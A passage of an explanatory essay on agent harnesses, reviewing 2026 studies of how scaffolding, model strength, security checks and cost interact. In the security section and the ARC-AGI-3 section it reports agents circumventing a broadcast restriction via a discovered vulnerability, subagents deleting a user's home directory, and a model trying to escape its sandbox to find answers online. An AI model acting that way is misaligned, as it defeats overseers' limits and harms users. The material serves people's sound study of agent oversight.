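His safest prediction is that models won't soon be able to read a specification from a developer's mind. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, found a similar problem among people who build agents for software engineering. Between February and May 2026 they interviewed 20 practitioners at 12 organisations, then surveyed 80 practitioners to test how widely the findings held. One interviewee explained that some knowledge about a codebase is shared only by word of mouth. A developer can ask a colleague why the code is written a certain way, but an agent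 can retrieve only what someone has written down.

A better model doesn't remove this need, because the missing information was never in its training data or context window. But it can change how people supply that information. Some interviewees' teams have their agents stop and ask for missing information rather than guess, and 83.5% of survey respondents rated this practice effective. People still have to decide what they want, but they may not have to write it all down before the agent starts.

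Evaluations also go stale, which is a problem for Khattab's list. Of the 20 interviewees, 18 described having no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. One said that public benchmarks became useless within about a quarter because developers optimised for them. Another pointed out that old tests may reject a solution better than the one the test writers had in mind. A developer who keeps the tests and replaces everything else can therefore end up judging a new model by outdated criteria.

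### Predictable tasks

On High Signal, Martin recommended workflows for jobs whose steps are known in advance, such as migrating an old codebase or running a suite of tests. He said workflows would be fine for many of the problems people want agents for, and pointed to Roast, a framework that Shopify built for its own workflows.

This advice is consistent with his essay because the fixed steps don't make up for a weakness in the model. A team wants the same tests to run on every change so that it can compare the results and see what the system did. Even if a model could choose better tests each time, the results would be harder to compare. Code is also better than a model at some things. Khattab observes that when ordinary software feeds one function's output into another, the code guarantees the right order, whereas a model has to get it right every time.

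Tasks are rarely predictable from start to finish. A migration may follow the same sequence for every file and still turn up a bug that takes several attempts to fix. Martin proposes putting an agent inside the workflow, so that the program fixes the sequence and the agent handles the step that needs trial and error. This makes the choice between a workflow and an agent less stark than it looks in his essay. It also means that when a new model comes out, the developer only has to re-examine how much of the job each agent should get.

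### Security, cost and the user

Some structure exists to meet the needs of the people around the model. In his April 2026 post for Anthropic, Martin accepts three such reasons for structure: security, cost and user experience.

Martin illustrates the security argument by comparing a general tool with a dedicated one. Claude can do almost anything with bash, a tool for running command-line instructions, but the harness receives only a string of text whether the command lists files or deletes them. A dedicated tool has named arguments of known types, such as a recipient and a message, so the harness can check them, block the action, show it to the user or log it. Martin suggests using reversibility to decide which actions need a dedicated tool. The harness can ask the user to confirm an action that would be hard to undo, such as a call to an outside service. It can also block Claude from overwriting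 a file that has changed since Claude last read it.

Martin built something similar into an email agent while he was at LangChain. The agent checked for new mail every ten minutes and asked him before sending a reply or ignoring a message. He told High Signal that background agents need such checkpoints because, without them, an agent on the wrong track can do a lot of work before anyone notices.

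Better models may not make these limits less necessary. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described an agent in a live product that was not allowed to broadcast messages. It spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got round the restriction, where a weaker model might have given up. In another incident, an agent started several thousand subagents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. The researchers recommend enforcing high-risk limits in the software rather than in the prompt, by restricting what the agent can access and intercepting its tool calls. In the survey, 80.8% rated this effective, the third-highest rating of the study's 12 practices.

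Even so, Martin thinks developers should keep re-examining these choices. Claude Code has an automatic mode, still experimental when he wrote, in which a second Claude reads each bash command and judges whether it is safe. He says this can reduce the need for dedicated tools. But he would use it only for tasks where the user trusts the general direction, and he still sees a place for dedicated tools in some high-stakes actions. The security boundary remains, but a model now enforces part of it, which seems a weaker guarantee than a rule in code because the second model can also make mistakes.

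The structure that controls cost follows from how Anthropic charges for its models. Claude's API doesn't retain earlier turns, so the harness resends the instructions, tool descriptions and whole history every time. Anthropic can cache the start of this text and charge 10% of the normal input price to reuse it, provided it hasn't changed. If an agent sends the same 20,000 tokens of instructions on each of 50 turns, it uses a million tokens at full price. If every turn after the first uses the cache, the cost is equivalent to 118,000 full-price tokens, ignoring any charge for storing them.

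To get this saving, a harness has to put stable material first and add new instructions at the end instead of editing the old ones. It also shouldn't switch models or change the list of tools mid-session. These rules restrict the design quite a lot. Because they depend on pricing and not on Claude's ability, a smarter model wouldn't make them obsolete, though a change in prices could.

### What developers expect to last

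Some of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed had seen old structure become a burden. One cited Sutton's essay and said the fallbacks a weaker model had needed "turned into shackles" once the model improved. Another said that a design pattern used today may later become an anti-pattern.

One interviewee, who builds the harnesses for coding agents, predicted that the next model release would replace "shallow, surface-level scaffolding" but not context management, context compression or fast verification. The researchers turned this into advice to separate durable scaffolding from mechanisms that only compensate for a model's current weaknesses. In the survey, 67.9% of respondents rated the advice effective, ranking it ninth of the 12 practices. They did not rate the prediction itself, so the claim that these three things will last rests largely on one person's judgment.

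The sample also limits what the study can show. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and all of them described agents they had helped build. The researchers recruited 55 of the 80 survey respondents through Prolific, a service that pays people to join studies, and excluded those who couldn't describe an agent they had built.

The prediction that fast verification will stay useful is the safer one. However good a model becomes, running its code is a quick way to find out whether the code works, and the result doesn't depend on the model's own assessment. Context management is less certain, because Martin expects models to take over many of the decisions it involves. It could still be needed even if he is right. As long as context windows are finite and tokens cost money, something has to select what goes into the context, though the rules for selecting it may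 not stay in the developer's code.

Providers can also change a model even when the developer changes nothing, and one interviewee reported that such an update could make a whole system better or worse. A developer may therefore need a deleted workaround again, so it is practical to keep the old version of the code and the tests that justified removing the workaround.

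## What comparisons of agent harnesses have found

In 2026 researchers began publishing comparisons of a kind missing from Martin's essay, in which they ran the same model in several harnesses or several models in the same harness. Most of these studies test coding agents rather than research assistants, and they are relevant to his thesis but were not written in response to his essay. Some found that the choice of harness barely affects the score, while in one case a new harness more than tripled it.

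### Do the gaps shrink as models improve?

If better models outgrow their scaffolding, the choice of harness should matter less with each generation. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found this pattern in public results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. It analysed 19 agents that used 14 models and eight harnesses. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the OpenHands harness fixed 53.0% of the bugs and the SWE-agent harness fixed 33.6%, a gap of 19.4 percentage points. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the gap between the same two harnesses was 3.8 points. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between two harnesses was 0.9 points.

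SWE-agent's instructions run to about 350 characters, while OpenHands's run to 5,602 and set out a workflow in eight phases. OpenHands is therefore the more prescriptive harness, and it had a large advantage with the older model but a small one with the newer. Martin would expect this pattern, though the two harnesses also differ in their tools.

A benchmark near its ceiling could produce the same pattern. All 19 agents failed to fix the same 55 bugs, so scores effectively top out at 89%, and two harnesses that both score about 79% have little room to differ. Comparing failure rates gives a rough check. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-agent failed 1.41 times as often as OpenHands. The ratio was 1.13 with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 1.04 for the two harnesses running Opus 4.5. This ratio falls too, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

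More seriously, the steady decline depends heavily on which pairs of harnesses happened to be on the leaderboard. The 0.9-point gap for Opus 4.5 is between OpenHands and a harness from Sonar, because the data contain no SWE-agent result for that model. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the data contain a third result, 76.8% in a harness from EPAM-AI. Counting it widens that generation's gap from 3.8 to 10.2 points, and SWE-agent then fails 1.44 times as often as the best harness, a slightly higher ratio than in the generation before. Each agent also tried each bug only once.

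An agent's score can also vary widely between harnesses on a test that the best agents have nearly mastered. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involve rerunning the code behind a scientific paper. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.1% in OpenCode, 92.3% in Claude Code and 100% in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent. The smaller gaps mean little because there were so few tasks and reasoning settings varied between runs, but a gap of 44 points is hard to dismiss. Part of the cause seems to be that GPT-5.4 read answers off images of charts in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex runs. Agents that resorted to this after abandoning the paper's code were right only about half the time.

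On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long multilingual workflows, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 18.5 points across harnesses, and its successor Opus 4.8's by 22.5. The score of the open-weight model GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point. Both Claude models did best in Claude Code and worst in Codex, so the differences may be due more to running a model in a rival's harness than to the model's need for structure.

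Data from Ramp, a business software company, point the other way. Ramp ran coding models in their vendors' harnesses and in a generic one that offers only bash. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) noticed that the strongest models lost little in the generic harness. Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 points and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4, whereas the much weaker GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8. But GPT-6.1 Terra also lost 9.8 points, while Muse Wonder, which scores about the same on the ability index micjm uses, lost only 0.8. General ability may well reduce a model's dependence on its harness, but it isn't the only factor.

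### Do strong models do better with less structure?

Martin's stronger claim is that old structure holds a good model back, not just that it matters less. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Freehand*. Their harness, developed at Microsoft Research and several Chinese universities, gives the model a prompt of about 200 words and a single tool, bash. The model sets its own time limit for each command and edits its own conversation history, which other harnesses compact automatically at a fixed threshold. After every turn, a meter shows how much context, money and time the model has used. By comparison, Codex starts with about 15,100 tokens of fixed instructions and 23 tools, according to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*.

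The team tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon on five benchmarks, including tests of command-line and desktop work. Freehand beat the vendor's own harness in all 11 combinations tested, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. The margin was widest on OSWorld 2.1, a desktop benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% in Freehand at $3.96 per task and 68.3% in Codex at $14.94.

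With lower-tier models, the vendors' harnesses again scored higher, by 5 to 7 points according to alokrm's *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (2026). Martin's thesis predicts this crossover, but his essay had no data on it. However, Zeng and colleagues compared model tiers rather than generations, so their results show the pattern at one moment, not over time. The only comparison from an earlier moment is a loose one. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 49.6% in Codex CLI and 33.9% in Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately small harness, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026).

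Freehand also beat a bash-only harness that still set the workflow and time limits for the model. Its advantage therefore doesn't come only from having few tools, and some of it probably comes from leaving those decisions to the model. The comparison with the vendors' harnesses is harder to interpret because they are products for many kinds of user, and some of their extra instructions and tools serve purposes that a benchmark doesn't score. Freehand has no sandbox by default, as alokrm notes.

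In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) instead added structure one piece at a time. The researchers, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, used MLE-bench, which turns past Kaggle machine-learning competitions into tasks for agents. They kept the model, hardware and time budget the same in each comparison.

The largest gain came from letting the model read files and run programs in a coding environment, compared with having it write a whole script in one reply, which the harness ran before sending back any errors. Further structure added little. The researchers tried four ways of directing the search for a better solution, such as always refining the latest attempt or always starting afresh. The results differed by at most 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, too little to distinguish from chance. A single 24-hour session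 in which the agent made these choices itself, a setup they call Malena, won medals more often than any of the four.

Adding more agents didn't help either. On a smaller set of 14 tasks, Malena won medals in 55.7% of runs. When it was encouraged to delegate to subagents, the rate was 45.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Running three copies that could message one another lowered the rate to 33.3%, a drop well outside the margin of error.

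The team then ran four published systems unmodified. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of competitions and the best of the four in 47.1%. One of the elaborate systems beat Malena only with Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, and its lead was within the margin of error. *Harness-Zero* (2026) provides stronger evidence that small models need help from a harness. In that paper, a harness optimised for a chemistry task raised a small Qwen model's score from 16% to 48%.

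Less structure wasn't cheaper here. Malena's model fees came to $12.12 per run, about six times those of a rival called AiScientist, because one long session rereads its growing history on every turn. AiScientist regularly starts fresh sessions. (Renting the hardware cost more than either.)

The Apple study also helps clarify what Martin means by structure. Its biggest improvement came from adding a shell to the harness, but a shell is not structure in Martin's sense, because it gives the model a new ability and leaves the model to decide how to use it. Martin's term applies to additions like a search procedure, which fixes that choice in advance.

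### Training and the harness

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training now lets models do what the outer program used to do. Early harnesses ran the model's code, returned the errors and decided what to try next because the model could only produce text. Developers now train models to use tools inside coding environments, so a model can learn to do all this itself. If they are right, this training is how models come to make such decisions, as Martin forecast they would. The traces are consistent with this explanation. Without instructions to do so, Malena tried a range of techniques early on and concentrated on refining its results towards the end. But the researchers didn't compare the same model with and without this training, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

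Some developers deliberately train a model to do what its harness did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "harness distillation", in which a developer uses a specialised harness to guide training and then discards it. The obvious method, fine-tuning a model on records of its own work in the specialised harness, left its score on a chemistry task unchanged at 12% because the model kept trying to call tools it no longer had.

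Training can also tie a model to one harness, as it may have tied Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Code. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a project called Polar, which used reinforcement learning to train the same model in different harnesses. The model's score rose by 22.6 points in Codex but by only 0.6 in Qwen Code, presumably because it was already well adapted to Qwen Code, which comes from the model's own maker. The paper also cites work by Kim and colleagues, in which agents trained in a minimal harness got much worse when the available tools changed.

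### How much does the harness still matter?

NVIDIA announced the most dramatic result in favour of harness engineering in August 2026. In *NVIDIA AVO Reaches 100% on ARC-AGI-3*, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The company credited the design of the system as well as the model.

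Eight days earlier, the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), had reported a result that makes the custom design look less important. The developer Jeremy Berman gave Opus 5 a Claude Code environment, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened so far. He wrote no code or elaborate prompt for the games. The model scored 96.2% on the 25 public games and wrote 269 programs along the way, including simulators of some of the games. ARC Prize measured the official score of 30.2% in its own tests, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of the improvement seems to have come from giving the model a computer, which also had the biggest effect in Apple's study.

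GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% when Berman ran it in the same setup, but in seven of 25 sessions it tried to break out of the sandbox to look for answers online.

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) compared a general agent with one he had designed for ARC-AGI-3 and found that specialised structure still helped. The general agent scored lower even with GPT-5.6 Sol. The specialised agent had no extra information about the games, but it organised the work by level and attempt, and a script handled restarts. Giving the general agent the same kind of restart script closed 34–60% of the gap. Its instructions had already explained when to restart, so the model evidently didn't always follow them.

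The gains didn't carry over reliably to other tasks. Telling the general agent to stop and report difficulties raised its ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points and usually helped in a set of mazes, but had no consistent effect on command-line tasks. Practising on seven tutorial mazes made GPT-5.5 worse at the eighth. The changes that improved game scores also used more tokens, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation.

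Large gaps also appear outside games. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares harnesses on realistic workflows, and Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, reports a 23.8-point spread between its best and worst configurable systems on 106 tasks. He also describes a test of ten coding harnesses in which GLM-5.2 scored from 23.2% to 52.4%. The same model gained nothing from elaborate harnesses in the Apple study by Brilliantov and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because that study tested whether a complicated harness beats a good simple one, while the gap between the best and worst harness mostly measures how much a bad harness can lower scores.

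The harness can also change the cost far more than the score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, mostly within the margin of error. But with Qwen, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose's 28,000. The agents took similar numbers of turns, so OpenCode used far more tokens per turn. The difference in cost may be smaller, because OpenCode's total includes cheaper cached tokens and the harnesses count tokens differently. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* (November 2026) made a larger comparison, of 22 harnesses and five models, and found that the most expensive harness cost between 1.8 and 5.0 times as much per task as the cheapest.

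### Separating the model from the harness

Researchers can't always tell how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and chance differences between repeated runs. The interaction arises when a harness suits one model better than another, and it can be larger than the effect of either the model or the harness alone.

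Li and colleagues' data contain a striking case. They tested five models in four configurable harnesses, along with two vendor pairings, on three benchmarks. These are four of their results on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with averages added:

| Model | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | 54.8% |
| Average | 53.2% | 45.2% | 49.2% |

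On average, models score eight points higher with OpenHands than with PI, a harness with very little structure, but the effect depends on the model. Switching from OpenHands to PI lowers Claude's score by 27 points and raises GPT's by 11. The switch also reverses the models' ranking, so a leaderboard that used only one of these harnesses would give a clear but misleading picture of which model is stronger.

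Part of the explanation is how the harnesses handle agents that get stuck. PI doesn't stop a command that hangs, and 34 runs across two benchmarks ended with the agent waiting for output that never came. GPT set its own time limits on most commands, so it could manage without a default. OpenHands ends a run when an agent repeats the same failing action. This cut off 48 runs in which another model, Kimi K3, kept sending an incomplete edit request. Kimi did best on all three benchmarks in openJiuwen, a more supportive harness.

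These results complicate the case for minimal harnesses, because Claude and GPT are both strong models and only one of them did well in PI. Freehand also leaves time limits to the model, and Opus 5.5 did well there, which may be because the newer model sets them better or because Freehand's short prompt explains them better. Either way, the number of tools or lines of instructions poorly predicts whether a harness will suit a model.

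Combining different types of task can hide a difference between harnesses in the same way. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran 80 private coding tasks in Anthropic's agent kit and in LangChain's Deep Agents, the harness Martin had been using in January. Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost the same in both, with 48.8% in Anthropic's kit and 50.0% in Deep Agents. But in Anthropic's kit it scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 tasks that involved working in an existing codebase and 23.7 points higher on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

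The scoring rules can affect the comparison. Of the 81 runs that Arjmandi's time limit cut off, 22 had already produced a working solution. A harness that keeps checking finished work loses points under a strict time limit, though a user who can wait a few more minutes might prefer it.
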